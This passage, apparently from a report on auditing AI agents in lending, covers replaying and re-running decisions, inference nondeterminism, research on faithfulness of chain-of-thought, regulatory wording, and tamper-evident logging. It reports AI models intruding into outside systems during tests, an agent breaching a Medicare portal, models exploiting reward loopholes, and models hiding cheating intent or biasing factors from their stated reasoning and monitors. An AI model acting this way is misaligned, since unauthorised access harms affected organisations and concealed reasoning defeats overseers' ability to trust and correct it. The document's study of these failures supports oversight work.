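Reading the record means following the stored steps, such as the six above. It requires no model, works for as long as the lender keeps the files, and is the only one of the three activities that deals purely with what happened.

Replaying means running the harness again with the stored model outputs and tool results instead of live ones. The harness is ordinary software, so it should behave as it did before if the lender also stored everything else that can vary, such as the time of day and any random numbers. A replay can show whether the harness dropped a page of the credit file or used an outdated lending policy, and engineers can use it to test a fix on the original case. The replay has to block real actions, such as sending the applicant a second letter.

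A replay cannot show what the model would have done in other circumstances. If engineers change the harness in a way that alters the model's input, the stored output is still a response to the old input, and the replay is invalid from that point on.

Re-running means sending the stored context to the model again. This lets an investigator test what caused a decision. For example, the lender could remove the bankruptcy from the context and see whether the model still refuses. But each run generates a new answer, which may differ from the original even if the lender changes nothing.

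### Why the same input can give a different answer

A model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same input always produces the same text.

Rerunning a prompt at temperature zero often doesn't reproduce the original output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reported 80 different answers when Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All thousand answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

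This happens because computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, so the same request can produce slightly different results at different times. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text that follows builds on that choice. The answer an applicant gets may therefore depend slightly on how busy the server was at 10:02 that morning.

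Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of operations no longer depends on batch size, and all thousand answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the run time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version, with an average slowdown of about 34%, for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. This version can also reproduce answers at higher temperatures by fixing the random numbers in advance.

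These methods help a lender that runs its own model, but not one that uses a commercial provider that hasn't adopted them, because the customer can't control the batch. Even on the lender's own servers, the guarantee holds only for the same hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of graphics processors can significantly change the answers, especially from models that reason at length before they answer, because an early difference has more text to grow in. A lender that wants to re-run decisions exactly should therefore also record its hardware and software versions.

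If the lender can't repeat the decision exactly, it can re-run it many times with and without the bankruptcy in the model's context. If the model refused the applicant in 80 of 100 runs with the bankruptcy and 15 of 100 without it, that would be good evidence that the bankruptcy made a refusal much more likely, though it would not prove what determined the original decision.

Once a provider withdraws a closed model, its customers can no longer re-run a decision and can only read or replay their records, however thorough those are. A newer model given the same context may decide differently for reasons unrelated to the case. A lender that uses an open-weight model can keep a copy to re-run.

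### Anthropic's stored test runs

Two investigations in 2026 depended on stored records of agent runs. In the first, Anthropic found that its Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company found the first three by searching about 141,000 stored test runs with the help of an AI agent. In August, while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it discovered a set of runs that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

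Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million runs. A first pass flagged 9.2 million runs with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months even though a record of it existed.

Anthropic had each model's written reasoning, every action and every result from runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which is a far better record than most organisations could hope for. It also had the models, so it could edit the context and restart a run from any point.

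Re-runs showed that reading the record alone had been misleading. One model called off its attack when it realised that its surroundings were real, but it continued the attack in most cases when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points, so the good outcome may have been luck. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic strengthened the evidence at one point in the run that the surroundings were real, the share of re-runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Anthropic had at first accepted the models' stated beliefs as the explanation, and it now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

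The experiments had limits. A Claude model had to simulate the replies of outside systems in the longer re-runs, and a run restarted halfway still includes its earlier misbehaviour. Anthropic found no single root cause in its training data and had not yet studied the January incident in the same depth.

Anthropic held nearly all the evidence. It notified the affected organisations, published the complete record of the most serious run and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. Its records still covered only one side of events. For example, Anthropic believes that the 15 outside machines affected in the most serious incident all belonged to security companies, but only the owners' records could confirm this.

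### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, one organisation suffered the breach and another held the record of the agent's run. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament.

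OpenAI had a record of the run but did not look at it for almost two months. Its security team documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A 30-day deletion schedule would have destroyed the evidence by then. It would also have destroyed Anthropic's record of the January incident.

OpenAI waited another four weeks before telling Services Australia. On 10 September it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first read the email the next afternoon. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), had already published guidance on 24 July telling organisations to log their agents' actions and outcomes and to keep agent activity visible throughout a task. Such logs belong to whoever runs the agent. A portal's owner can at most record the requests that reach its server, and that record doesn't include the agent's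 task or the rest of its run.

Services Australia therefore had to start from OpenAI's description. Its staff spent several days checking whether the weakness was real and confirmed it on 15 September. OpenAI had offered "supporting evidence" in its first e-mail, but the agency did not contact the company for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

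Two days later the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this and that a forensic investigation was still under way. Yet OpenAI's e-mail of 10 September, made public later, said that the model had created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI's records had supported at least part of Albanese's statement, but the public could not tell this from its published account.

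It was harder to establish whether the agent had reached personal information. OpenAI wrote in its e-mail that its review had found "no evidence" that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Albanese was similarly careful, saying that no personal information was "believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). A full record of the run would strongly support both statements, because it would contain everything the portal returned to the model. Services Australia would need its own server logs from the same hour in June to check that record independently.

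## Does an agent's stated reasoning explain its decision?

If the corrected score still falls in the middle band, the lending policy leaves the outcome to the model's judgement, and the Tier 1 trace of the declined loan contains no account of that judgement. At Tier 2, the agent must also write its reason before each tool call, and the harness logs the text.

The resulting entries usually read well. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether such text is true by comparing the reasons a model writes with the factors shown to have changed its answer. They call this match faithfulness.

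### How the reason gets into the log

A simple way to collect reasons is to give every tool an extra argument called "reason" and have the harness reject any call that lacks one. The argument's position matters because a model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. The reason can affect the decision only if the model writes it first. Once the model has written "refuse", any reason it adds can only justify the refusal.

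Logging the reason early also guards against hindsight bias, which is why FINOS asks organisations to record decision information as it arises rather than reconstruct it later.

An agent's stated reason can be false even if the agent wrote it before refusing. The model has processed its whole context before it writes the first word of the reason, and by then a refusal may already be almost certain. The reason would then justify a settled outcome, even though its timestamp is earlier than the refusal's.

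A Tier 2 entry for the declined loan might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason | The score of 612 falls in the middle band. The applicant has two late payments, and her debts are high relative to her income. The lending policy advises caution when both are present. |
| Alternatives | Offer a smaller loan. Rejected because it would not reduce the risk enough. |
| Confidence | 0.87 |
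| Next action | Refuse application 4417 |

A reviewer could check every factual statement in this entry and find no error. The late payments are in the credit file, the debts are on the application form, and the policy contains the passage about caution. But the entry omits the invented bankruptcy. If removing the bankruptcy cut refusals from 80 to 15 out of 100 re-runs, as in the earlier example, the entry would mislead the reviewer about which factor mattered most.

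### Native reasoning, summaries and demanded reasons

Reasoning text can reach the log from three sources. If the log stores all of it in one field without labeling the source, the text is hard to interpret later.

| Text | Where it comes from | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Native reasoning | The model writes it before answering, because its developer trained it to work through problems in text | It may omit factors that affected the answer |
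| Provider's summary | A second model condenses the native reasoning | Either model may be responsible for an omission |
| Demanded reason | The model writes it because the harness requires it | The model may have settled the matter earlier, in text the customer cannot see |

The practice of hiding a model's reasoning spread after OpenAI's o1, the 2024 model that FINOS gives as its example. According to the providers' 2025 documentation, OpenAI withheld the raw reasoning of o1's successors and returned a summary if the customer asked for one. Google offered summaries for its Gemini models. Anthropic returned the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then switched to summaries in May with Claude 4 and told customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team. DeepSeek returned R1's full reasoning, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can log everything it generates.

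Under FINOS's rule, an organisation could not fully reach Tier 3 with most of the leading closed models of that period. Anthropic changed its practice within three months, so a lender should record in its ADR the exact model version it calls and what that version returns.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a different model summarized the reasoning, and the reasoning model never saw the summary. If a summary omits the bankruptcy, an investigator cannot tell whether the reasoning also omitted it.

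Hidden reasoning also weakens the argument that a logged reason explains a decision because it was written before the tool call. A model may reason privately for several pages, decide to refuse, and only then write the reason that the harness requires before the call.

### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers can test faithfulness without looking inside a model. They ask it a question, then ask again with something added that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes, the addition probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation would mention the addition.

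*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. In one test, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 saw a few worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A), and then chose (A) more often on new questions. In a second test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, only one mentioned what had biased the model.

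Models trained to reason at length were more likely to mention what influenced their answers, but omissions were still common. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, tested six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a note that presented the answer as improperly obtained. Among cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint presented the answer as improperly obtained, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%.

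Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful entry is not evidence of honesty. Further training on hard problems raised the share of faithful explanations at first, but the share levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

The same team also trained models in environments with a planted loophole that earned a high score for a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the loophole on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six environments, the loophole appeared in their stated reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases.

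These figures count omissions in cases that the researchers selected because a hint had worked, so they do not mean that three-quarters of all stated reasoning is false. Both models are also old. The experiments do establish that a model can use a piece of information, write a plausible argument that leaves it out, and give the reader no sign of the omission.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, tested models without hints, using pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. A model sometimes answered yes to both and supported each answer with a different argument. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Contradictions this plain were already rare in the better models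 of early 2025, including the two that often left hints out of their stated reasoning.

Hiring is a closer comparison to lending because neither decision has a single right answer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models CVs that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or sex. When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning discussed qualifications and gave no sign of this bias. A lender would not find such a bias by searching its Tier 2 log for mentions of race.

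Anthropic's re-runs of its 2026 security incidents provide similar evidence from agents at work. Claude Mythos 5's written statements about whether its target was real poorly predicted whether it went ahead with the attack.

### When the model needs the text

A model can use a planted hint without writing out any reasoning, because the hint contains the answer. Critics of the hint studies therefore argue that the results are a poor guide to harder tasks, where the model has to work through intermediate steps and the written reasoning is part of the calculation.

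In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning. They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. The results depended heavily on the task. The model's answers with and without reasoning differed less than 10% of the time on three of eight sets of questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems.

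METR revisited the hint design in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), using hints that a model could exploit only by working through several steps. The reasoning then almost always showed that the model had used the hint. Even when a model did not openly acknowledge the hint, another model could usually detect its use from the reasoning.

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes one. When a task required reasoning to compute the answer, models could hide a forbidden objective from a monitor only with considerable help, such as detailed human instructions or special training.

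OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) compared a wider range of models and tasks. A monitor that could read the reasoning predicted misbehaviour much better than one that saw only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning generally helped. Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor this way, but none could be monitored perfectly. These results concern native reasoning, which OpenAI can read in full but its customers cannot.

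For the loan agent, the value of a stated reason therefore depends on the step. The agent probably needs a written calculation to work out what the applicant can afford from six months of irregular income, and a reviewer can check the figures for mistakes. The applicant, however, is asking why a score of 612 with some blemishes led to a refusal, and the agent can decide that without any written steps. It can judge from a general impression of the file and then compose a reason, so this step resembles the hint experiments.

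Training can make a model's stated reasoning less informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention in its reasoning. Few lenders train their own models, but a harness can apply a weaker form of the same pressure. If it rejects any reason that mentions a forbidden factor and lets the model try again, the log will fill with acceptable reasons whether or not the decisions improve. The harness should at least keep the rejected attempts.

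### Does asking for a reason change the decision?

A written reason becomes part of the context for everything that follows, so Tier 2 can alter the agent as well as record it.

Agents sometimes perform better when they write out their reasoning first. In *ReAct* (2022), Yao and colleagues found that agents in a simulated online shop completed 40% of the tasks when they wrote a thought before acting and 30% when they only acted. Anthropic (2025) tested a "think" tool, which only gives the model a place to write before its next action. In simulated airline customer service, where the agent has to follow a detailed policy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rose from 37% to 57% when it had the tool and examples of how to use it. In simulated retail service, the tool alone raised the rate from 78% to 81%.

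Written reasoning does not help with every kind of task. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) reviewed more than 100 papers and found that it helped mainly with mathematics and logic. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu et al., 2024) identified tasks where it hurt performance, mostly ones where people also do worse when they have to explain themselves. On one test of recognising patterns that are hard to put into words, o1-preview scored 36 percentage points lower than GPT-4o, which answered directly.

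Models that already reason before answering gain less from being told to think step by step. When Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave such models that instruction, accuracy hardly improved and answers took 20 to 80% longer.

None of these experiments tested loan decisions. A lender that moves from Tier 1 to Tier 2 should treat the change as a new version of its agent. Before switching, it should run both versions on past applications to see whether the one that writes reasons refuses noticeably more people in the middle band. It should also avoid requiring reasons only during an investigation, since the agent under investigation would then differ from the one that made the decision.

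### What a confidence score is worth

FINOS asks for a confidence score at Tier 2 where feasible, and the sample entry gives 0.87. The model generates this score as text, like the rest of the entry, rather than measuring it.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are correct. For example, about nine in ten decisions marked 0.9 should be right. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023) found that models were usually overconfident. Their scores clustered between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five, much as people tend to talk about confidence.

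Other results are more favourable. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that, for models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was often better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found that, in 33 of 36 settings, reasoning models were better calibrated than similar models that did not reason at length.

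All three studies used questions with known answers. A lender can check an agent's confidence in its approvals against repayment, but not its confidence in refusals, because the lender doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. The best available substitute is to have experienced staff decide a random sample of the refused cases without seeing the agent's decision, then measure how often they agree with the agent at each level of confidence.

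Many firms will want to use the confidence score to decide which cases a person should see. The Financial Stability Board's consultation report of June 2026 gives a low score as an example of when a person might step in. That is reasonable if the lender has first shown that decisions with low scores are wrong more often. The invented bankruptcy would probably not trigger such a rule, because the model treated it as a fact, and a bankruptcy is a strong reason for a confident refusal.

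Repeating the decision is often more informative than reading the stated reasoning. If the model refuses the same application in 55 of 100 runs, the outcome was close to a coin toss, even if the log shows high confidence. A stable answer can still be wrong, because a model given the same false bankruptcy record in every run will give much the same answer each time.

### The Financial Stability Board's wording

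The dispute over stated reasoning reached financial regulation in the summer of 2026, when a Financial Stability Board consultation set out twelve voluntary practices for financial firms that use AI. Practice 3, on documentation, suggests keeping more detailed records for generative and agentic AI where appropriate. Its examples include prompt versions, model settings and "chain-of-thought logging to help explain outputs". Chain of thought is a model's step-by-step reasoning text.

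Comments were due by 22 July, according to the FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026). FINOS's *Response to Consultation* placed the phrase in Practices 8 and 9, on explainability and performance, but it appears under Practice 3. The response asked for "decision and action traceability" instead.

The slip matters because the same idea appears elsewhere in different words, so replacing one phrase would not have removed it. A note to Practice 8 describes firms developing ways to trace and evaluate an agent's "full reasoning path". Practice 10, on human oversight, suggests documenting "the reasoning at each autonomous decision point", along with the tools and data the agent used and the final outcome.

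The board was aware of the problem. An annex to its consultation report describes an insurer that uses a language model to help process claims. The insurer has the model show its steps and finds them useful, but does not rely on them as proof, because it knows of research in which a model described one set of steps and may have followed another. It therefore limits the system to some of its claims staff, requires qualified people to review the output, and allows none of it to go directly to customers.

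FINOS's proposal is consistent with its own demand for written reasons at Tier 2 only if "traceability" means that an audit relies mainly on inputs, actions and outcomes, with the stated reason as a supplement. MI-21 does not say this. It warns that the text may be incomplete when a provider hides reasoning, but it does not warn that reasoning captured in full may still be wrong.

The evidence supports FINOS's criticism of the phrase "to help explain outputs" more than it supports FINOS's remedy. A firm that logged only decisions and actions would lose the written calculations that reviewers can check and the passages that reveal a model's mistake or bad intention. Practice 3 would have been sounder if it had kept the logging but said its purpose was to find leads to investigate, because its wording makes firms more likely to treat the model's stated reasoning as the explanation.

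The board's final report, published in mid-October 2026, calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. *FSB警告自主AI风险上升 金融机构须强化人类监督* (2026), a short item on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, adds that the board dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and now warns that AI reasons differently from people and may interpret its goals in unexpected ways. That warning fits FINOS's concern, but neither news report mentions the logging phrase, so they don't show whether the board accepted FINOS's amendment.

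### Checking the facts a reason cites

The lender can make stated reasons easier to test by having the harness require the model to name the policy clause it applied and list each piece of data it relied on, with its source and value, instead of writing a free paragraph. An ordinary program then looks up each item before the refusal goes through.

If the model's reason had cited the bankruptcy, the entry would have had to point to a field in the credit bureau's file. The program could have checked that field without knowing how the model reached its decision. It would have found no bankruptcy there, blocked the refusal and sent the case to an employee, and the applicant would never have received the letter.

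Checking citations catches false statements but not omissions, so it does not flag the sample entry, in which every cited fact is correct. It can also pass a clause that exists but does not apply, because the program can more easily confirm that the policy has a passage about late payments than judge whether two late payments are enough for a refusal.

A partial remedy is to check the whole context as well as the cited facts. For the declined loan, a program could compare the model's summary with the credit file at step 3, when the bankruptcy first appeared. The lender would then catch the error even if the model never cited the bankruptcy as a reason.

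### Changing one input

To find an omitted factor, the lender has to re-run the case many times with and without that factor and compare the refusal rates. This is a counterfactual test, a check of what would have happened if one thing had been different.

More runs make the comparison more precise. With 100 runs of each version, the difference between 80 and 15 refusals is 65 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. With ten runs of each, the difference between six refusals and four is 20 points, but the margin is more than 40, so the lender could not distinguish the difference from chance.

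The investigator also has to decide whether to undo the item's other effects. The bankruptcy appears in the summary and also lowered the score. Removing it from the summary while leaving the score at 612 measures its direct effect on the model's judgement. Recalculating the score as well measures its total effect on the outcome. The applicant mostly cares about the total effect, while an engineer trying to fix the agent needs both.

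If the investigator leaves the original reason in the context and re-runs only the final tool call, the model will probably follow that text and refuse again. The model should therefore write a new reason in every run. To measure how much the text itself influences the decision, the investigator can instead edit the original reason and leave it in the context.

Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) took real mortgage applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked language models whether to approve them. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white applicants. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher to be approved at the same rate. Instructing the models to decide without bias removed the gap in approvals. Reading the models' reasons for individual decisions could not have measured the gap or shown that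 the instruction worked.

In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues compared such tests with models' explanations. They used a language model to identify the main concepts in a question and write realistic versions with one concept changed, then compared each concept's measured effect on the answer with how often the explanations cited it. Some explanations concealed the influence of a person's social identity, and some made misleading claims about which evidence had affected the answers to medical questions. A lender could apply the same comparison to a sample of its refusals each month to learn which factors its agent tends to leave out of its explanations.

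The method has weaknesses. It only tests the factors someone thinks to change, and a credit file contains many. Some edits produce unlikely applicants, such as a person with a very low income and a very large mortgage, and the model's response to them may mean little. When either of two factors would have been enough for a refusal, removing just one leaves the result unchanged, and a careless investigator would conclude that neither mattered. The results also describe how the model tends to behave, which may not explain the particular answer the applicant received.

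The Financial Stability Board's consultation lists sensitivity tests among the controls for systems that firms cannot fully explain, along with stricter limits on use, comparison with other models and closer human review. It also describes Project Noor, in which the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, is building tools for supervisors to examine firms' models. The tools should show which factors influenced a decision and how sensitive the decision is to change.

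If such controls are not enough, the consultation advises firms to consider a more explainable system even if it performs worse. For the loan agent this would be fairly easy. The language model could still collect and summarise documents, and a conventional scorecard could decide the middle band by adding a fixed number of points for each factor. The lender could calculate exactly how many points the applicant lost on each factor, and could give her those figures if the law entitled her to reasons. The lender would still have to check that the facts entered into the scorecard were true.

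## How can a log show that nobody has altered it?

The trace of the declined loan is evidence against the lender because it shows the model adding a bankruptcy that the credit bureau never reported. Anyone who can edit the lender's database could remove the bankruptcy from the trace before the applicant's lawyer asks for the file. The edited trace would look like an ordinary refusal based on a middling score and two late payments. The cryptographic part of Tier 3 is meant to let an outsider detect such an edit.

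### Resistance, evidence and independent checking

FINOS calls a log tamper-resistant if its records are hard to alter, and tamper-evident if a third party can detect an alteration. It treats independent verifiability as a further step, because even a log with all the right fingerprints may be checkable only by the company that runs it.

Write-once storage, the usual form of tamper-resistance, accepts new records but does not allow old ones to be changed or deleted for a set period. This stops most careless or opportunistic edits, but its security depends on the device operating correctly, as Crosby and Wallach point out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. An outsider usually has to trust that the lender set up the device properly and never switched the protection off.

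Cryptography can provide evidence that someone has tampered with a log, but it can't prevent the tampering. Schneier and Kelsey note in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting log entries, and that preventing deletion requires hardware such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. FINOS overstates what cryptography can do when it asks in one place for cryptographic protection "to ensure audit records cannot be altered after creation".

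### A fingerprint for each record

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often called its fingerprint or hash. The same input always gives the same fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The SHA-256 fingerprint of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, or to work out an unknown input from its fingerprint except by guessing.

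Since changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, the lender has to write its records in one fixed format. Otherwise, one program might store the score before the late payments and another after them, or one might write 612 and another 612.0. A person would read these as the same record, but their fingerprints would differ. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed standard format for agent logs, therefore requires a particular set of rules for writing JSON, a common text format for data, and forbids any other. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a compact binary format instead, on the grounds that JSON's handling of decimal numbers, field order and accented characters is too error-prone. Either choice works as long as the writer and the checker follow the same rules.

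### Linking the records in a chain

Storing a fingerprint next to each record achieves little by itself, because an insider who changes a record can replace its fingerprint too. A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous fingerprint in each new one:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th record, hᵢ is its fingerprint, ‖ means joining two pieces end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every record before it.

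Take three records from the loan case:

- e₁, the credit bureau's reply: two late payments, no bankruptcy
- e₂, the model's summary: two late payments, one bankruptcy
- e₃, the refusal

The lender stores the fingerprints h₁, h₂ and h₃ alongside the records. To check a record, an auditor recomputes its fingerprint from the record and the previous stored fingerprint, then compares the result with the fingerprint stored for that record. Suppose an insider deletes the bankruptcy from e₂.

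| What the insider does | Check of record 1 | Check of record 2 | Check of record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes record 2 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Also replaces h₂ | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Also replaces h₃ | Passes | Passes | Passes |

After the first step, the edited summary no longer matches h₂. Replacing h₂ fixes that but breaks the next check, because the lender computed h₃ from the original h₂. To hide the edit, the insider has to recompute every fingerprint from the edited record to the end of the chain. Removing a record from the middle or swapping two records also makes a check fail.

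### Rewriting and truncation

The main weakness of a hash chain, shown in the last row of the table, is that anyone who can write to the whole file can recompute all the fingerprints, because the formula is public. Formatting and hashing a record takes about 0.11 milliseconds by the timings in Sharif's draft, so the lender could rewrite a chain of a million records in under two minutes.

An insider can also delete records from the end of the log. If the insider deletes e₃ and h₃, the two remaining records pass every check, and an auditor who sees only those two can't tell that there was a third. This attack, called truncation, requires no recomputing.

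Sharif's draft gives every session its own chain, and the first record in each chain points to nothing before it. This makes a variant of truncation possible. If the lender treats each application as one session, it could delete an applicant's entire session and every other chain would still verify. The draft recommends, but does not require, storing each session's final fingerprint in a separate append-only system, which would reveal the deletion.

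An insider can rewrite or truncate a log undetected because the insider controls everything the auditor relies on. The remedies differ mainly in what they protect and from whom.

### Signatures

The owner of a private key uses it to create a digital signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. If the lender keeps its private key in a separate, well-guarded device, an engineer with access to the database can recompute the chain but can't sign the new fingerprints. Signatures are optional in Sharif's draft. According to the draft, signing takes one to two milliseconds per record, at least ten times as long as hashing.

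A signature also commits the lender to what it signed. For instance, the lender could print the log's latest fingerprint and its signature on the applicant's refusal letter. If the lender later produced a different signed history, the applicant could use the letter to show that it had signed both versions.

Without such an earlier copy, though, a signature doesn't protect against the lender itself or an intruder who steals the signing key, since either can sign a rewritten log.

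### Keys that change

A logging system can limit the damage from a stolen key by using each key for a single record and then destroying it. An intruder who takes over the logging machine then cannot forge entries from before the takeover. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee developed this idea in the late 1990s and called the property forward integrity.

Schneier and Kelsey built a full logging system on this principle and described it in the journal paper *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The logging machine and a separate trusted machine start with the same secret key. The logging machine uses the key to seal the first entry with a message authentication code, a fingerprint that only someone with the key can compute. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old key. The trusted machine keeps the first key, so it can compute all the later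 ones and check every seal.

Suppose an intruder breaks into the lender's logging machine at 14:00. The current key is in memory, but the key that sealed the refusal at 10:02 is gone, and the intruder can't run the hash function backwards to recover it. The intruder could delete the refusal but not write a valid substitute. Schneier and Kelsey also end each log with a sealed closing entry. An intruder who cuts the log short can't create a valid closing entry at the earlier point, so the trusted machine will detect that it is missing. The same changing keys encrypt the entries, so the intruder can't read old ones.

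No security measure, including this scheme, can make log entries reliable once an intruder has taken over the machine, because the intruder then controls what it writes. Schneier and Kelsey therefore treat the frequency of contact with the trusted machine as adjustable. A machine that attackers might capture every minute would have to send out its entries about every minute.

The same secret key creates and checks the seals, so whoever holds the first key can forge the entire log. If the lender holds it, the scheme protects the lender from intruders but gives an applicant no proof that the lender hasn't altered the log.

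### Merkle trees

Checking one record against the latest fingerprint in a chain requires all the records after it. In the applicant's lawsuit, those records could include the files of every later applicant. With a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, the check requires much less data.

If the lender has eight records, it hashes each one to get a fingerprint, then joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. Repeating this step leaves two fingerprints and then one, called the root, which changes if any record changes.

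To show that record 3 is in the tree, the lender provides the record and an inclusion proof, which consists of three fingerprints: that of record 4, the combined one for records 1 and 2, and the combined one for records 5 to 8. The checker hashes record 3, combines the result with each of the three fingerprints in turn, and should arrive at the root. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million records needs about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. The applicant could check her own refusal without seeing anyone else's file.

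A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log only added records to an earlier one. Suppose the log had four records yesterday and has eight today. Yesterday's root covers records 1 to 4, which now form the left half of the tree. The lender provides the combined fingerprint of records 5 to 8, and the checker joins it to yesterday's root and hashes the pair. If the result is today's root, the lender has not changed the first four records. Logs of other sizes take a few more fingerprints. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) describes the arrangement that makes this efficient, in which complete parts of the tree stay the same as new records are added on the right.

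Crosby and Wallach (2009) developed this kind of tree, which they call a history tree, for logs kept by an organisation that nobody trusts. In a log of 80 million events, proving that a randomly chosen event was present might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, but took three kilobytes with the tree. Their prototype recorded far more events than a loan agent would produce: 1,750 per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other machines did the signing.

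Crosby and Wallach also do not count a log as tamper-evident unless someone audits it, because a keeper who knows that nobody will audit a particular entry can alter that entry without being caught. In their design, clients pass each new signed root to auditors immediately, and at least one auditor must be honest.

The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to confirm they have reached the right website. If someone obtains a false certificate for a bank's site, the bank can find it in the logs. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency systems, Certificate Transparency uses Crosby and Wallach's tree. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) credits Certificate Transparency with bringing the technique to the scale of the internet.

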